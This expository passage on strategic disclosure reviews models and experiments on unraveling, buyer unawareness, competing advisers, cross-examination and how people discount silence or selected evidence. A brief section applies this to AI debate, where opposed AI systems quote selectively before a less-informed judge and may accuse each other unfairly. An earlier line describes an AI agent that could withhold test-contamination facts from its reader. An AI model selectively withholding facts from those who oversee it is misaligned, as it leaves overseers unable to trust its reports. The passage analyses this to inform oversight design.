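If the five durability grades are equally likely, the unaware buyer's estimate is 0.6 too high on average, and her errors all favour the seller. Milgrom's proof of full disclosure fails here because it depends on the buyer's estimates being right on average. The skeptical investor who faced a persuader met that condition because, although she misjudged many funds, her overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

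Halpern and Piermont describe the same failure with restaurant hygiene grades, which run from A to F. Unraveling works when patrons know the system, but a patron who has never heard of the grades can conclude nothing from a window with no grade posted. Owners may also hide good grades. If the owner of a B restaurant expects such patrons to think that inspectors only pass or fail restaurants, he may not post his B, even though it is above average.

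### Writing a game that the players see differently

A standard game tree sets out every move the players could make, and assumes that all the players have the same tree in mind. This assumption fails in the helmet example, because the seller knows about the durability test and the buyer does not. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) instead represents the game as a collection of trees. The largest tree contains every path the game could take. The smaller trees leave out some of these paths and show the game as a less aware player sees it. At any point in the largest tree, a player may believe she is in a smaller one. She cannot foresee becoming aware of paths that she can't currently imagine.

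In their example, a good has low or high quality, and it may or may not have a further feature. The feature makes a low-quality good worse and a high-quality good better. The buyer is at first aware only of quality, and values the good as if it lacked the feature. The game runs as follows:

1. Chance picks one of the four combinations, and the seller sees which.
2. He shows the buyer a certificate, which may be vague but must be true.
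3. If the certificate mentions the feature, she becomes aware of it. She now has the large tree in mind, with all four combinations, and can reason about why he brought the feature up.
4. If the certificate does not mention it, she has only the small tree in mind, where the good is simply low or high.

In the small tree, a seller who certifies "low quality" appears to the buyer to have disclosed everything. A seller whose low-quality good has the harmful feature can therefore show that certificate, and she will buy as much as if the feature were absent. She cannot hold his silence about the feature against him, because her tree does not include it. A seller whose high-quality good has the feature will tell her about it, since she will then buy more.

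Heifetz and colleagues analyze this game using prudent rationalizability rather than equilibrium. An equilibrium presupposes that the players know each other's strategies, usually from experience, but a buyer who becomes aware of something new during the game can't have learned how sellers treat it. Prudent rationalizability removes, round by round, the strategies that no sensible belief could justify. "Prudent" means that each player must give some probability, however small, to every strategy of the other player that has survived so far.

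With a fully aware buyer and a product graded from 1 to 5, the rounds follow the unraveling argument from the top grade down. At first, a buyer who sees only "at least a 3" could sensibly buy the right amount for any grade from 3 to 5. A seller with a 5 might therefore sell less with a vague certificate, so he proves the 5. Sellers with lower grades then do the same in turn.

Prudence makes the buyer skeptical. Without it, she could see a vague certificate and assume that the seller had a 5. When she is aware of everything, the procedure ends in the same full disclosure that Milgrom and Roberts found. She still works out the quality if she is unaware of the feature, but she learns nothing about the feature.

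### When a seller does bring it up

A buyer who hears of a new possibility from an interested party should ask why he told her. *Unawareness and strategic announcements in games with uncertainty* (Ozbay, 2007) models an announcer who can tell an unaware decision maker about new contingencies before she acts. In the version that Heifetz and colleagues analyse, the announcer has one of four pieces of private information and could mention two new contingencies. Mentioning both would be imprudent unless he had one particular piece, so a decision maker who hears about both can infer that he has it.

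Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer who does not know her supplier's costs and has not thought of some of their possible levels. If she has overlooked the possibility of very high costs, a supplier with ordinary costs may gain by pointing it out, because he then looks better by comparison. If she has overlooked only low costs, Francetich and Schipper find that no supplier tells her about them.

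A seller may also profit from bidders' unawareness through the terms of sale he sets. Li and Schipper (2024) model an auction in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its characteristics, and a bidder leaves out any characteristic she is unaware of. The seller earns an extra "unawareness rent" by choosing the entry fee well.

### An experiment with an unaware buyer

*Disclosure under Unawareness* (Li and Schipper, 2017) tested the prediction with 378 participants at the University of California, Davis. The seller earned $4 for each unit the buyer bought, and the buyer could buy one to four units. For 15 rounds, the product varied only in quality, which was 2 or 3. The seller could send a vague message about the quality but not a false one. Participants changed partners and roles from round to round.

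In round 16 the product also had a feature, a or b. In the control treatment, both players learned this before the seller chose his message. In the unawareness treatment, the seller still did, but the buyer found out only if he mentioned it. The table gives the buyer's payoff in dollars. An unaware buyer saw only the payoffs for feature b, the same ones she had used in the first 15 rounds.

| Units bought | Quality 2, feature a | Quality 2, feature b | Quality 3, feature b | Quality 3, feature a |
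|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 20 |

The test concerns products with quality 2 and feature a. A buyer who knows both facts should buy one unit, which earns her $14. If she is unaware of the feature and hears only that the quality is 2, she should buy two, which earns her $8 and raises the seller's income from $4 to $8. The theory therefore predicts that the seller will disclose both facts in the control treatment and leave out the feature in the other.

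Of the 189 pairs in round 16, 58 had this product. The outcome matched full disclosure in 15 of 35 control pairs (43%) and in 5 of 23 pairs with an unaware buyer (22%). The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak, because chance would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 8% of the time if the treatments made no difference. The standard for full disclosure was also stricter with an unaware buyer, because the seller had to mention the feature. A control seller who said only "quality 2" met the standard if the buyer drew the right conclusion and bought one unit.

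A later version of the paper casts more doubt on the explanation. Li and Schipper (2025), whose online appendix covers samples from China as well as the United States, again report results in line with the prediction, but they traced the result to buyers who became confused when sellers naively mentioned the feature. In the theory, disclosure fails because sellers keep quiet, so the experiment supports the predicted outcome much better than the predicted cause. The theory also did poorly in the control treatment, where it predicted full disclosure every time but fewer than half of the pairs achieved it.

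### Why a better-informed adviser may be harder to discount

The theoretical case for worrying about unawareness does not depend on this experiment. It can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. To discount for what an adviser has left out, a receiver needs a list of what he could have said.
2. Her list can include only the kinds of fact she is able to conceive of.
3. The more an adviser knows that she does not, the more of his facts are missing from her list.
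4. Her skepticism therefore protects her least against the advisers who know most.

The first premise is too strong, because knowing how many facts there are can replace having a list of them. If the buyer knows that the laboratory issues three grades for each helmet and she sees only two, she can assume the missing grade is a 1 without any idea what it measures, and unraveling works as usual. Knowing only the probability of each possible count is less useful, but it was enough to make Dziuda's investor right on average.

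Her list stops at what she can conceive of, but that may include more than she could name. A buyer who has never thought about wear may still think of "other safety problems" as a category. This gives her something to ask about, but she can't tell how far to lower her estimate unless she also knows roughly how many problems the category covers and how serious they could be.

The third premise holds for only some kinds of knowledge. A laboratory that measures impact protection to two decimal places has more precise information than one that grades it from 1 to 5, but the buyer can still imagine any result it might report. She is more likely to be misled when the adviser knows about attributes she has never thought of. In the helmet example, each such attribute adds 0.6 to her average overestimate. An adviser who knows of ten could leave her six points too optimistic, provided that hearing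 about one doesn't lead her to suspect the others. An AI research agent may likewise know that some of the test questions were in a model's training data, while the reader of its write-up has never heard that this can happen.

The models above also assume that the adviser knows what the buyer is unaware of. If the helmet seller wrongly thinks she is unaware of durability, she will take his silence to mean a 1. A seller with a 2 should therefore stay silent only if he thinks it more likely than not that she is unaware. A seller with a 1 has nothing to lose by staying silent. So an adviser who has just met the buyer may be more forthcoming than one who knows her well.

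### A discount for facts she cannot name

People often suspect they are missing something but can't say what. Halpern and Piermont represent this with "shadow propositions", which stand in for facts a person thinks may exist but can't describe. When she becomes aware of a new fact, she matches it to a stand-in and rules out the possibilities that had no stand-in for it.

For example, suppose the buyer believes there is a 0.90 probability that she has thought of every attribute, a 0.07 probability that she has missed one and a 0.03 probability that she has missed two. Then somebody mentions durability, and she learns that she had missed at least one. The probability that she is still missing another is now 0.03/0.10, or 0.30, up from the 0.10 probability she first gave to missing anything. Finding one gap should therefore make her considerably more suspicious that there are others. If she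 had been certain that she had thought of everything, the model would not constrain what she believes next.

The difficulty is setting the starting probabilities. She could check how often something she had never considered turned up after her past purchases, but she only knows about the omissions that came to light, so this record is probably too favourable. She also has to guess how much an unknown attribute matters. Knowing the number of unknowns would help a good deal. In *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences*, Ma and Schipper (2017) separate knowing this number from not knowing it in an experiment on lotteries. In one treatment, participants know that they are unaware of some outcomes but also know how many outcomes there are.

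Even a discount of the right average size recovers only part of what the buyer has lost. In the helmet table, helmets whose sellers stay silent about durability have an average durability grade of 2, but the buyer treats them as having a 3. If durability is the only thing she has missed, taking one point off each of these helmets makes her right on average. But she then rates all of them at 11, when their true totals range from 10 to 12.

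The discount may not make sellers more open either. If she deducts the point no matter what a seller says, he has no new reason to mention durability. If she restores it for any seller who volunteers an attribute she had not considered, he can mention the choice of colours and still leave out durability.

### Asking open questions

The buyer in Heifetz and colleagues' game cannot ask questions, but most real buyers can. A real buyer might ask, "What do laboratories test helmets for?" She is asking only for the names of the attributes, but these are nearly as useful as the grades, because once she has heard of durability, she can count a missing durability grade as 1. But the seller can choose which names to give her, just as he chose which grades to show. He can truthfully answer "Impact, certainly, and ventilation" and leave out durability.

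A better question is "Is there anything you haven't told me that would lower my opinion of this helmet?" The word "anything" covers attributes she could not name. If the seller is not allowed to lie, he can answer "no" only when he is hiding nothing unfavourable, so she can treat any other answer as a "yes".

This works only if the ban on lying also covers a false "no". Like the sender in Lou's model, the seller cannot prove that he has shown everything, so the buyer has little reason to believe his "no" unless he expects to suffer if the truth comes out later. He may also honestly disagree with her about what would lower her opinion. If he answers evasively, she can infer that something is probably wrong, but not what it is or how serious it is. She must then go back to choosing a discount, or buy elsewhere.

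### Hearing it from a rival

A rival seller can help the buyer more than her own questions can, because he knows what to mention. Suppose the seller of a longer-lasting helmet tells her that helmets wear out. This doesn't reveal the first helmet's durability grade, but she now counts the missing grade as 1, and her estimate falls from 12 to 10. If the grade is above 1, the first seller will show it, so she ends up knowing the helmet's durability either way.

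Schipper and Woo (2019), in *Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning*, find a similar effect in a model of elections. Voters have not thought about every political issue and are unsure where the candidates stand. In a message, a candidate raises some issues and describes his position on them, and the description can be vague but not false. Each voter supports the candidate she expects to be closest to her on the issues that have come up. If candidates can send different messages to different voters, the outcome is the same as if every voter were aware of every issue and knew every candidate's position.

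In this model, competition is needed to overcome voters' unawareness but not their uncertainty. A single adviser was enough for Milgrom and Roberts's well-informed decision-maker but may not be enough here, because a lone candidate may never raise an issue that voters have not thought of. Schipper and Woo show that the result can fail if candidates cannot target their messages or if voters' political reasoning is limited. In the second case, allowing candidates to campaign against each other restores the result.

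Targeted messages have a different effect when there is only one seller. Li, Peitz and Zhao model a monopolist who sells to both aware and unaware consumers. The larger the unaware share, the less likely he is to disclose information. More precise targeting leads him to disclose more, but only because he can inform the aware consumers without informing the others. When a candidate doesn't mention an issue to a voter, an opponent may raise it, but the monopolist has no rival who could inform his unaware customers.

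Whether a rival speaks up depends on his own interests. If every helmet on the market cracks after three years, none of the sellers gains by mentioning durability.

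## Opposed advisers and cross-examination

Two advisers who want opposite decisions cannot both gain by withholding the same fact. In Milgrom and Roberts's model with a single adviser, the receiver must be skeptical and well informed to draw out what he knows. But they also find that when advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate her need for skepticism and prior knowledge.

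In the earlier example, an appraiser held a product's certificate and might have worked for the owner or for a rival bidder. Suppose instead that the owner and the bidder each send an appraiser, and both appraisers hold the certificate. The naive receiver believes a certificate if she sees one and otherwise assumes the average grade, 3. The owner's appraiser will show a 4 or a 5, and the bidder's will show a 1 or a 2. If the grade is 3, neither gains by showing it, and her guess is right anyway. She is therefore never wrong, whereas with a single appraiser of unknown loyalty she was wrong in four cases out of ten.

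This would work whatever she assumed about silence. If her assumption is too low, the owner's appraiser corrects it, and if it is too high, the bidder's does. She doesn't need to know what either appraiser wants. She also doesn't need a list of the possible facts, because an adviser will bring up one she has never thought of if it helps his side.

The same is true of the fund with 50 points in its favour and 25 against. If the seller of a competing fund adds the 25 points that the first adviser hid, even a naive investor estimates the fund's quality correctly at 0.67. A skeptical investor who heard only from an adviser who might be a persuader would have estimated it at 0.74.

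### What the argument needs

Whenever the receiver would otherwise decide wrongly, there must be an adviser who:

- gains by correcting her;
- holds the missing facts;
- can prove them;
- has room to show them.

Gentzkow and Kamenica state Milgrom and Roberts's condition on interests more compactly, requiring that in each state of the world some sender wants that state to be known. Rivals can fail to meet this condition, like the helmet sellers whose products all crack after three years. Two sellers of competing funds will both keep quiet about a new tax on all such funds if hearing of it would make an investor leave her money in the bank. An adviser from the bank would tell her about the tax. If each fund instead had its own hidden fee, the sellers would find it harder to stay quiet, because each could win her business by revealing the other's fee.

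Competition can also work without opposed interests if the receiver wants what is best for the advisers. Suppose a manager wants to choose the office that gives her two departments the greatest total benefit. If she is about to choose the wrong office, at least one department would be better off in the right one, so it gains by showing her the facts. Milgrom and Roberts find that in other settings the receiver needs both competition and skepticism.

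The advisers must also have the facts. If the bidder's appraiser has the certificate only half the time, the naive receiver overestimates the product in one case in five.

Limited space does more damage. Suppose one AI agent promotes a method and another attacks it. Both have the results of the same ten tests, and each can report three. As before, a good method succeeds in 70% of tests and a bad one in 30%, and the reader thinks the two equally likely. About 62% of the time, she sees three successes and three failures, so she learns nothing. Otherwise one agent has fewer than three results that support its side, and she can work out the full record. The variance of her belief, which measures how much she learns, is 0.095. It would be 0.058 with the promoter alone and 0.183 if she saw all ten results. With fifty tests, both agents would almost always have three results that support their side,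 and she would learn practically nothing.

When proof costs money, adding advisers can leave the person they advise worse off. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, under some conditions, each adviser reveals less when he expects the others to reveal more.

Finally, the argument assumes that an opponent can only add information. In *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2024) compare this with a debate where the second speaker can only blur what the first has revealed, for instance with scandalous or entertaining statements. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the debate reveals the truth when speakers can add information and reveals nothing when they can blur it. Either speaker can force full disclosure in the first case and can keep the audience from learning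 anything in the second, so neither will accept an outcome that is worse for him than the one he can force.

### Competing senders in the laboratory

*Disclosure of information under competition* (Sheth, 2019) reports an experiment with 173 participants at the University of Nottingham. Each sender was given a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not misreport it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. Participants played 30 rounds without learning the results.

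In the competitive version, two senders each had their own number. The receiver guessed both numbers and chose the sender she preferred. The computer picked her preferred sender with 75% probability, and only the sender it picked earned anything. The table shows how often senders revealed each number.

| Sender's number | One sender | Two competing senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
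| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

Competition significantly increased disclosure of 2s, 3s and 4s. Receivers earned more on average, but mainly because they saw more numbers. Their guesses about hidden numbers did not differ significantly with and without competition, although the average hidden number fell from 1.85 to 1.62 under competition. If their guesses were the same, they overestimated hidden numbers by about 0.24 more with competition. Sheth attributes their optimism to underestimating how often senders reveal middling and high numbers.

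*Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition* (Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, 2025) finds a larger problem in an experiment where buyers bid for goods. Sellers again disclosed more under competition, but buyers, who had been somewhat skeptical of a single seller, became more naive, which cancelled the benefit of the extra disclosure. Describing the situation as competitive was enough to change how buyers behaved. The paper compares the buyers' response to the Peltzman effect, in which people take more risks when they feel safer.

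Both experiments suggest that competition gets sellers to say more, but neither showed that it makes buyers better at interpreting silence. Their results differ on whether buyers gain overall. Sheth's experiment also doesn't directly test the argument about opposed advisers, because neither sender could reveal the other's number. Senders disclosed more about themselves in order to be chosen, but they didn't expose each other's omissions.

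### Who should choose what to check

A receiver without a second adviser may be able to check some claims herself. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2018) tested whether she does better to choose which claim to check or to let the sender choose. The sender saw two cards, each with a value from 1 to 9, and reported their values to the receiver. Unlike the senders in most of the models so far, he could lie. The receiver then saw one of the cards and accepted or rejected the hand. She wanted to accept only if the two cards totalled at least 11, while he always wanted her to accept.

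If the sender chooses which card to show, he does best to show the higher one. The receiver should accept if that card is at least a 7. She then accepts some bad hands, such as a 7 and a 1, and rejects a few good ones, such as a 6 and a 5, but she is right in 66 of the 81 possible hands, or 81%. As long as she allows for his selection, she does better than if she saw a random card and ignored what the sender said, in which case she could be right only 75% of the time.

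If the receiver chooses which card to check, in theory she can do equally well but no better. Her best strategy is to check the higher claim and accept if it is true and at least 7. This strategy is part of an equilibrium only if senders with bad hands spread their lies over different totals. Suppose instead that they exaggerate just enough to reach 11, and that a sender claims a 7 and a 4. If the 7 turns out to be real, the other card is equally likely to be a 1, 2, 3 or 4, so rejecting would be right three times out of four. The receiver would have learned more by checking the 4.

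In the 2020 version of the paper, Burdea and colleagues report that senders who could choose which card to show usually showed the higher one and exaggerated the lower one. When receivers chose, they were less likely to see the higher card. But receivers' average payoffs were similar whoever chose, and below what the best strategy would have earned. When senders chose, receivers earned less than they could have because they did not respond consistently to what they saw. When receivers chose, some senders helped them by admitting to having bad hands.

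The experiment gives a receiver no strong reason to insist on choosing what to check. But the receiver there knew that there were exactly two cards, and the sender had to make a claim about each, so he could not hide the second card's existence.

### How cross-examination can make decisions worse

A lawyer who cannot prove that a witness has left something out can still question the witness. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a dispute between a plaintiff and a defendant. In their numerical example, each side is equally likely to be right. A weak piece of evidence always exists, and it favours the side that is right 70% of the time. Half the time, a decisive piece exists as well. Each side pays to search, and a successful search finds all the existing evidence. The plaintiff loses if neither side presents any evidence.

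A plaintiff who finds weak evidence that helps him and decisive evidence that hurts him will present only the weak evidence. If the defendant has also found the decisive evidence, he produces it and wins, as the argument about opposed advisers predicts. Otherwise, he can only use cross-examination to suggest that the plaintiff is hiding something. Cross-examination sometimes makes an honest plaintiff look dishonest, and it sometimes fails to expose a dishonest one.

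The defendant's lawyer wants the plaintiff to fail as often as possible. He therefore makes his questions so harsh that a failure only just persuades the arbitrator to rule for the defendant. Suppose that 1,000 plaintiffs present only a favourable weak piece and their opponents have nothing to show. About 172 of these plaintiffs are hiding the decisive piece, given the figures in the example. Cross-examination catches 146 of them, but 364 honest plaintiffs fail too. Half of the 510 who fail should have won, so cross-examination corrects 255 wrong decisions and creates 255 new ones.

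So far the arbitrator is no worse off, but both sides have less reason to look for evidence. The defendant can rely on cross-examination instead, and the plaintiff is less likely to win with what he finds. The arbitrator therefore has less evidence and makes worse decisions.

| Procedure | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds the evidence | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-examination | 86% | 50% | 76.8% |
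| Cross-examination only | 79% | 31% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination, then redirect | 84% | 41% | 77.4% |

Redirect examination, in which the plaintiff's own lawyer questions him again, fixes much of the problem. If the cross-examiner treats weak signs of concealment like strong ones, the plaintiff's lawyer can ask a question that distinguishes them. The cross-examiner therefore gains nothing from the weak signs and concentrates on the strong ones. Of 1,000 such plaintiffs, about 123 now fail, and ruling against them corrects 94 wrong decisions and creates 29 new ones.

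Questioning by the arbitrator would have the same effect if she could ask the same questions. Neither safeguard guarantees an improvement on having no cross-examination. When Fluet and Lanzi assume a different kind of test, in which answers more often look like concealment, correct decisions fall to 71.7% with cross-examination alone and 76.0% with redirect. These results come from a model in which the arbitrator correctly allows for how both lawyers choose their questions. A juror who takes every failed answer as proof of concealment could do worse.

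### AI systems as opposed advisers

Two AI systems can also act as opposed advisers by debating a question before a judge who knows less than they do. Suppose they debate whether a captain in a long story agreed to sail. The judge has not read the story, but software checks every quotation against the text. One system quotes "I will sail at dawn", and the other can quote the rest of his sentence, "if the doctor pays me first". Both systems have the whole story and can prove what is in it, so this setup meets most of the conditions above. A tight word limit could still leave the judge with three quotations on each side and no idea how many others there are.

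If judges answer more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, the cause may be something other than debaters exposing each other's omissions. One of the two debaters may always be defending the right answer, while a single adviser may be defending a wrong one unopposed. The judge may also see more of the story in a debate. A fairer comparison would give the judge two opposing statements with the same number of quotations as the debate, written by systems that cannot see each other's work. If judges do better when the systems can reply, researchers could then count how often a reply quotes something the other side left out, and how often such a reply changes the judge's answer.

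Fluet and Lanzi's model also suggests that a debater rewarded only for winning has reason to accuse its opponent of quoting selectively, even when the opponent has left out nothing important. The opponent should therefore be able to answer the accusation before the judge decides.

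## Whether people discount what they are not shown

In laboratory experiments, people lower their estimates when an interested adviser stays silent or chooses what to show them, but usually not by enough. Averages from two of the largest experiments suggest that people make roughly two-thirds of the adjustment they need. In one of them, multiplying the money at stake by ten made no noticeable difference, but giving clear feedback after every decision did.

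### Guessing a hidden number

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested unraveling in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* with a game much like Sheth's one-sender version. The sender reports or hides a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The receiver then tries to guess the number, in this version in steps of one half, and the sender wants the guess to be high. The 324 participants played 45 rounds at a Harvard Business School laboratory and changed partners at random.

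If unraveling were complete, senders would hide only 1s. The table shows what senders did when participants kept the same role throughout and got no feedback on their results.

| Secret number | How often senders reported it | Share of silences that hid it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 49% |
| 2 | 42% | 35% |
| 3 | 82% | 11% |
| 4 | 95% | 3% |
| 5 | 97% | 2% |

Senders nearly always reported high numbers, but unraveling stopped at the 2s. The average hidden number was 1.73, and receivers guessed 2.24 on average. A receiver who read nothing into silence would have guessed 3, so the average receiver lowered her guess by 0.76 when she should have lowered it by 1.27, which is 60% of the needed adjustment. Assuming the worst and guessing 1 would have been 0.73 too low on average, a larger error than her actual 0.51, because some senders with 2s and 3s also stayed silent.

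After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked participants what they thought the other side had done. Senders estimated that receivers guessed 2.27 on average when a sender stayed silent, which was almost exactly right. A sender who expects that guess gains by hiding a 2, so most senders who hid a 2 were responding sensibly to the receivers they faced.

Receivers judged senders less accurately. On average they thought senders reported 27% of their 2s, when the true figure was 42%, and they also underestimated how often senders reported 3s. They therefore overestimated how often a silent sender had a middling number. The contrast also appeared when participants switched between the two roles, so people who hid their own low numbers were too trusting of other people's silence. The receiver's task may be harder, because a sender knows his number and only has to predict one guess, while a receiver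 has to work out what senders with each of five numbers would do.

Some receivers were confused, and others may have guessed high to be kind to the sender. Jin and colleagues estimated both effects from the rounds in which senders reported their numbers. Receivers usually guessed those numbers correctly, and the estimated effects were too small to explain the errors receivers made when senders stayed silent.

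They also had some receivers play one more round for ten times the usual stakes. A computer took the sender's place and repeated a silence from an earlier round, so a high guess no longer helped anyone. Receivers still earned 9.3% less than the best guess would have earned on average, compared with 10.5% less in the ordinary rounds, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the secret number could be anything from 1 to 10, receivers again guessed too high after silence, averaging 3.42 when the true average was 2.62.

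### A second number

A receiver might notice an omission more easily if she can see what the sender chose to show instead. Suppose a firm sells its product in Boston and New York but shows investors only its New York results. The investors have good reason to suspect that Boston did worse. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tested this idea with 120 students at the University of Maryland. Half played a close copy of the game above. The other half played a version where the sender had two secret numbers and could report both, one or neither, and the receiver guessed each number. Participants played 50 rounds without feedback.

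| | One number | Two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| How often senders reported a 1 | 6% | 16% |
| How often senders reported a 2 | 29% | 51% |
| How often they reported a 1 or a 2, taken together | 16.5% | 33.4% |
| Average hidden number | 1.79 | 1.87 |
| Average guess about a hidden number | 2.25 | 2.58 |

Senders reported twice as many low numbers when they had two numbers instead of one, while their reports of 3s, 4s and 5s hardly changed. But receivers did not become more skeptical. The paper's introduction describes their guesses as close to 3, the average of all five numbers, though the reported averages are somewhat lower. By the measure used above, receivers made 62% of the needed adjustment with one number and only 37% with two.

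In 37% of the two-number rounds, senders reported one number and hid the other. In 87% of these cases, the hidden number was no higher than the one they showed. Senders expected receivers to allow for this and guess an average of 1.75 for a number hidden while the other was shown, and 1.97 when both were hidden. Receivers actually guessed about 2.60 when one number was hidden and 2.56 when both were. When Farina and Leccese asked receivers how likely each possible hidden number was, the receivers gave substantial probability to numbers higher than the one shown.

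Senders with a 2 would therefore have done better, on average, to hide it. They reported it half the time anyway, because they overestimated the receivers' skepticism. This mistake gave receivers information that they might not keep getting if senders learned how receivers actually guess.

### Evidence picked from a larger pool

The urn experiment by Farina and colleagues lets us compare silence with selection. The balls were lettered A to D, with more As and Bs in the red urn, and the sender knew the urn's colour. Depending on the version, he could show one ball or three, and he drew that many, or ten, or fifty. Each of the 414 students, from Columbia and New York University, played one of the six versions for 30 rounds. The results below come from the last 15 rounds, when participants had had time to learn.

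When senders could show every ball they had drawn, they showed about two-thirds of them. In theory, they should have shown at least about three-quarters, since they could safely hide only Ds. When they had ten or fifty balls to choose from, they filled at least 95% of the spaces. So senders hid bad balls when they had few good ones, and switched to picking the best when they had many.

Receivers noticed that a larger pool makes good balls less convincing. To measure how strongly they reacted, Farina and colleagues gave each report a grade average, with an A worth 4, a D worth 1 and a missing ball counted as a D. Receivers guessed the probability, in points out of 100, that the urn was red, and the researchers compared guesses for reports with the same average.

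| Balls shown | Balls drawn | Drop in guesses, compared with no selection | Drop that would have been correct | Share of the correct drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18.7 | 29.2 | 64% |
| 1 | 50 | 17.0 | 25.8 | 66% |
| 3 | 10 | 24.7 | 30.9 | 80% |
| 3 | 50 | 28.2 | 43.1 | 65% |

The correct drop does not always grow with the pool, because it depends on how senders actually behaved. These shares are similar to the 60% in the silence experiment, but they measure a change between versions of a game rather than the distance from a fully naive guess.

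Receivers also took into account how many balls the sender had to show. A sender who draws ten balls has less room to pick only the good ones when showing three than when showing one, so the same grade average should count for more with three balls. With ten balls drawn, guesses should have been 17.9 points higher for three balls than for one, but they were 8.4 points higher.

### Why selection misled receivers more than silence

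The next table shows how far guesses were above the correct ones on average, given what senders actually did.

| What the receiver saw | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| The only ball drawn | 5.0 too high |
| All three balls drawn | 3.3 too low (could be chance) |
| Nothing, when the sender drew one | 9.9 too high |
| Nothing, when the sender drew three | 14.6 too high |
| One ball chosen from ten | 11.6 too high |
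| One ball chosen from fifty | 10.1 too high |
| Three balls chosen from ten | 4.7 too high (could be chance) |
| Three balls chosen from fifty | 11.3 too high |

A report that showed no ball misled receivers about as much as one that showed a ball selected from many, but receivers saw far more of the selected reports. A sender with a single ball hid it about a third of the time, and each empty report caused an average error of 9.9 points, so empty reports added only about 3.4 points to the average error over all his reports (0.34 × 9.9). A sender who could show one of fifty balls nearly always had a good one, so selection affected almost every report he made and caused an average error of about 10 points, roughly three times as much.

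The version with three balls out of ten is a partial exception. Its average error over all reports was 5.3 points, almost the same as when the sender drew only three. Among reports with the same grade average, however, the error was about 6 points larger with ten balls than with three.

Besides being too optimistic on average, receivers respond inconsistently to the same evidence, which lowers the correlation between the urn's colour and their guesses. When senders showed three balls out of fifty, a receiver who responded perfectly could have reached a correlation of 0.39, but actual receivers reached 0.15. With three out of ten, the figures were 0.82 and 0.62. Senders conveyed more when they chose three balls from ten than when they drew only three, as the theory predicts, but receivers got no significant benefit.

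### Senders who avoid misleading

Most senders behaved much as the theory predicts. In 56% of cases, a sender made the predicted choice in at least four-fifths of the last 15 rounds. But Farina and colleagues found a minority whom they call deception averse. These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red, like everyone else, but held back the good ones and often showed their worst when it was yellow.

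These senders seem to dislike leaving the receiver with a false belief, even if every ball they show is real. They made up 9% of senders in the version with three balls out of ten, 17% with three out of fifty and 18% with a single ball. In the single-ball version, they often hid a good ball if the urn was yellow. Hiding a fact can therefore sometimes help the receiver, but only if she can tell why the sender hid it.

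Even a few such senders make a good report stronger evidence that the urn is red. If 17% of senders who can show one of fifty balls refused to show an A when the urn was yellow, an A would mean that the urn was red with probability 1/(1 + 0.83), or about 0.55, instead of 0.50. This is why receivers in that version could do better than equilibrium theory predicts. Their guesses were too high, but the correlation between colour and guess was 0.23, compared with a predicted 0.06.

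It is unclear how far such scruples hold outside the laboratory. With three balls out of fifty, deception-averse senders earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who always showed their best, a difference of about 17 cents at the experiment's exchange rate. An adviser with a large commission at stake would give up much more.

### Partial discounting or a mixture of people

If receivers make 60% of the needed adjustment on average, each may be making 60% of it, or 60% of them may be making all of it and the rest none. The evidence favours something closer to the second possibility. Jin and colleagues estimated how naive each receiver was, and most of the estimates were close to one extreme or the other. Farina and colleagues reproduced the pattern of errors in their data by assuming a fixed share of naive receivers, who take both selected evidence and silence at face value.

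A mixture of naive and skeptical buyers also fits the stalled unraveling. In the earlier example, sellers with a 2 stay silent once more than a third of buyers are naive. If 40% are, the average guess after silence is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1.5, or 2.1, so a seller gains slightly by hiding a 2 but loses by hiding a 3. Real senders were less consistent, but their cutoff between hiding and disclosing was about the same.

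Economists use the term "selection neglect" for the corresponding mistake with selected evidence, which is treating it as if it were a random sample. Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020) studied this mistake in settings modelled on the news. News sources often choose items by how well they fit what their audience already believes. Suppose six reports rate the economy at 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and an optimistic reader's news feed shows her only the three highest. Those three average 7, while all six average 5.

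Enke found that a substantial fraction of participants made this mistake. They averaged only the information in front of them and used that as their estimate of the whole. The 2017 version of the paper reports that some participants corrected fully for the selection, while many stated exactly the belief they would have reached by ignoring it completely. So here too the average seems to combine people who correct fully with people who don't correct at all.

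In *Complexity, Mental Frames, and Neglect*, Enke (2017) argues that people neglect missing information because the problem's complexity leads them to consider only part of it, not because they rush. Participants who neglected the information calculated deliberately and confidently. If Enke is right, urging people to concentrate harder may not help much, because they are already concentrating on the wrong question. The experiment with tenfold stakes also suggests this.

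Degan, Li and Xie (2023), in *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*, tested receivers in a setting closer to a scientific trial, where a persuader uses private information to choose which evidence to produce. Some decision makers faced a human persuader and others a robot. The human persuaders manipulated the evidence as theory predicts. Decision makers did not allow for this enough, though their behaviour mostly changed in the predicted direction between versions of the experiment. They still sometimes gained from the manipulation, as in the earlier example of the two trial sites.

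In theory, being able to manipulate evidence should sometimes hurt the persuader too, but Degan and colleagues found cases where it did not. One likely reason is that real decision makers were less suspicious than rational ones would have been.

### Food labels, hygiene grades, films and funds

Studies of real markets show fairly clearly that firms hold back unfavourable facts. What customers conclude is harder to establish, because a firm can have several reasons for silence.

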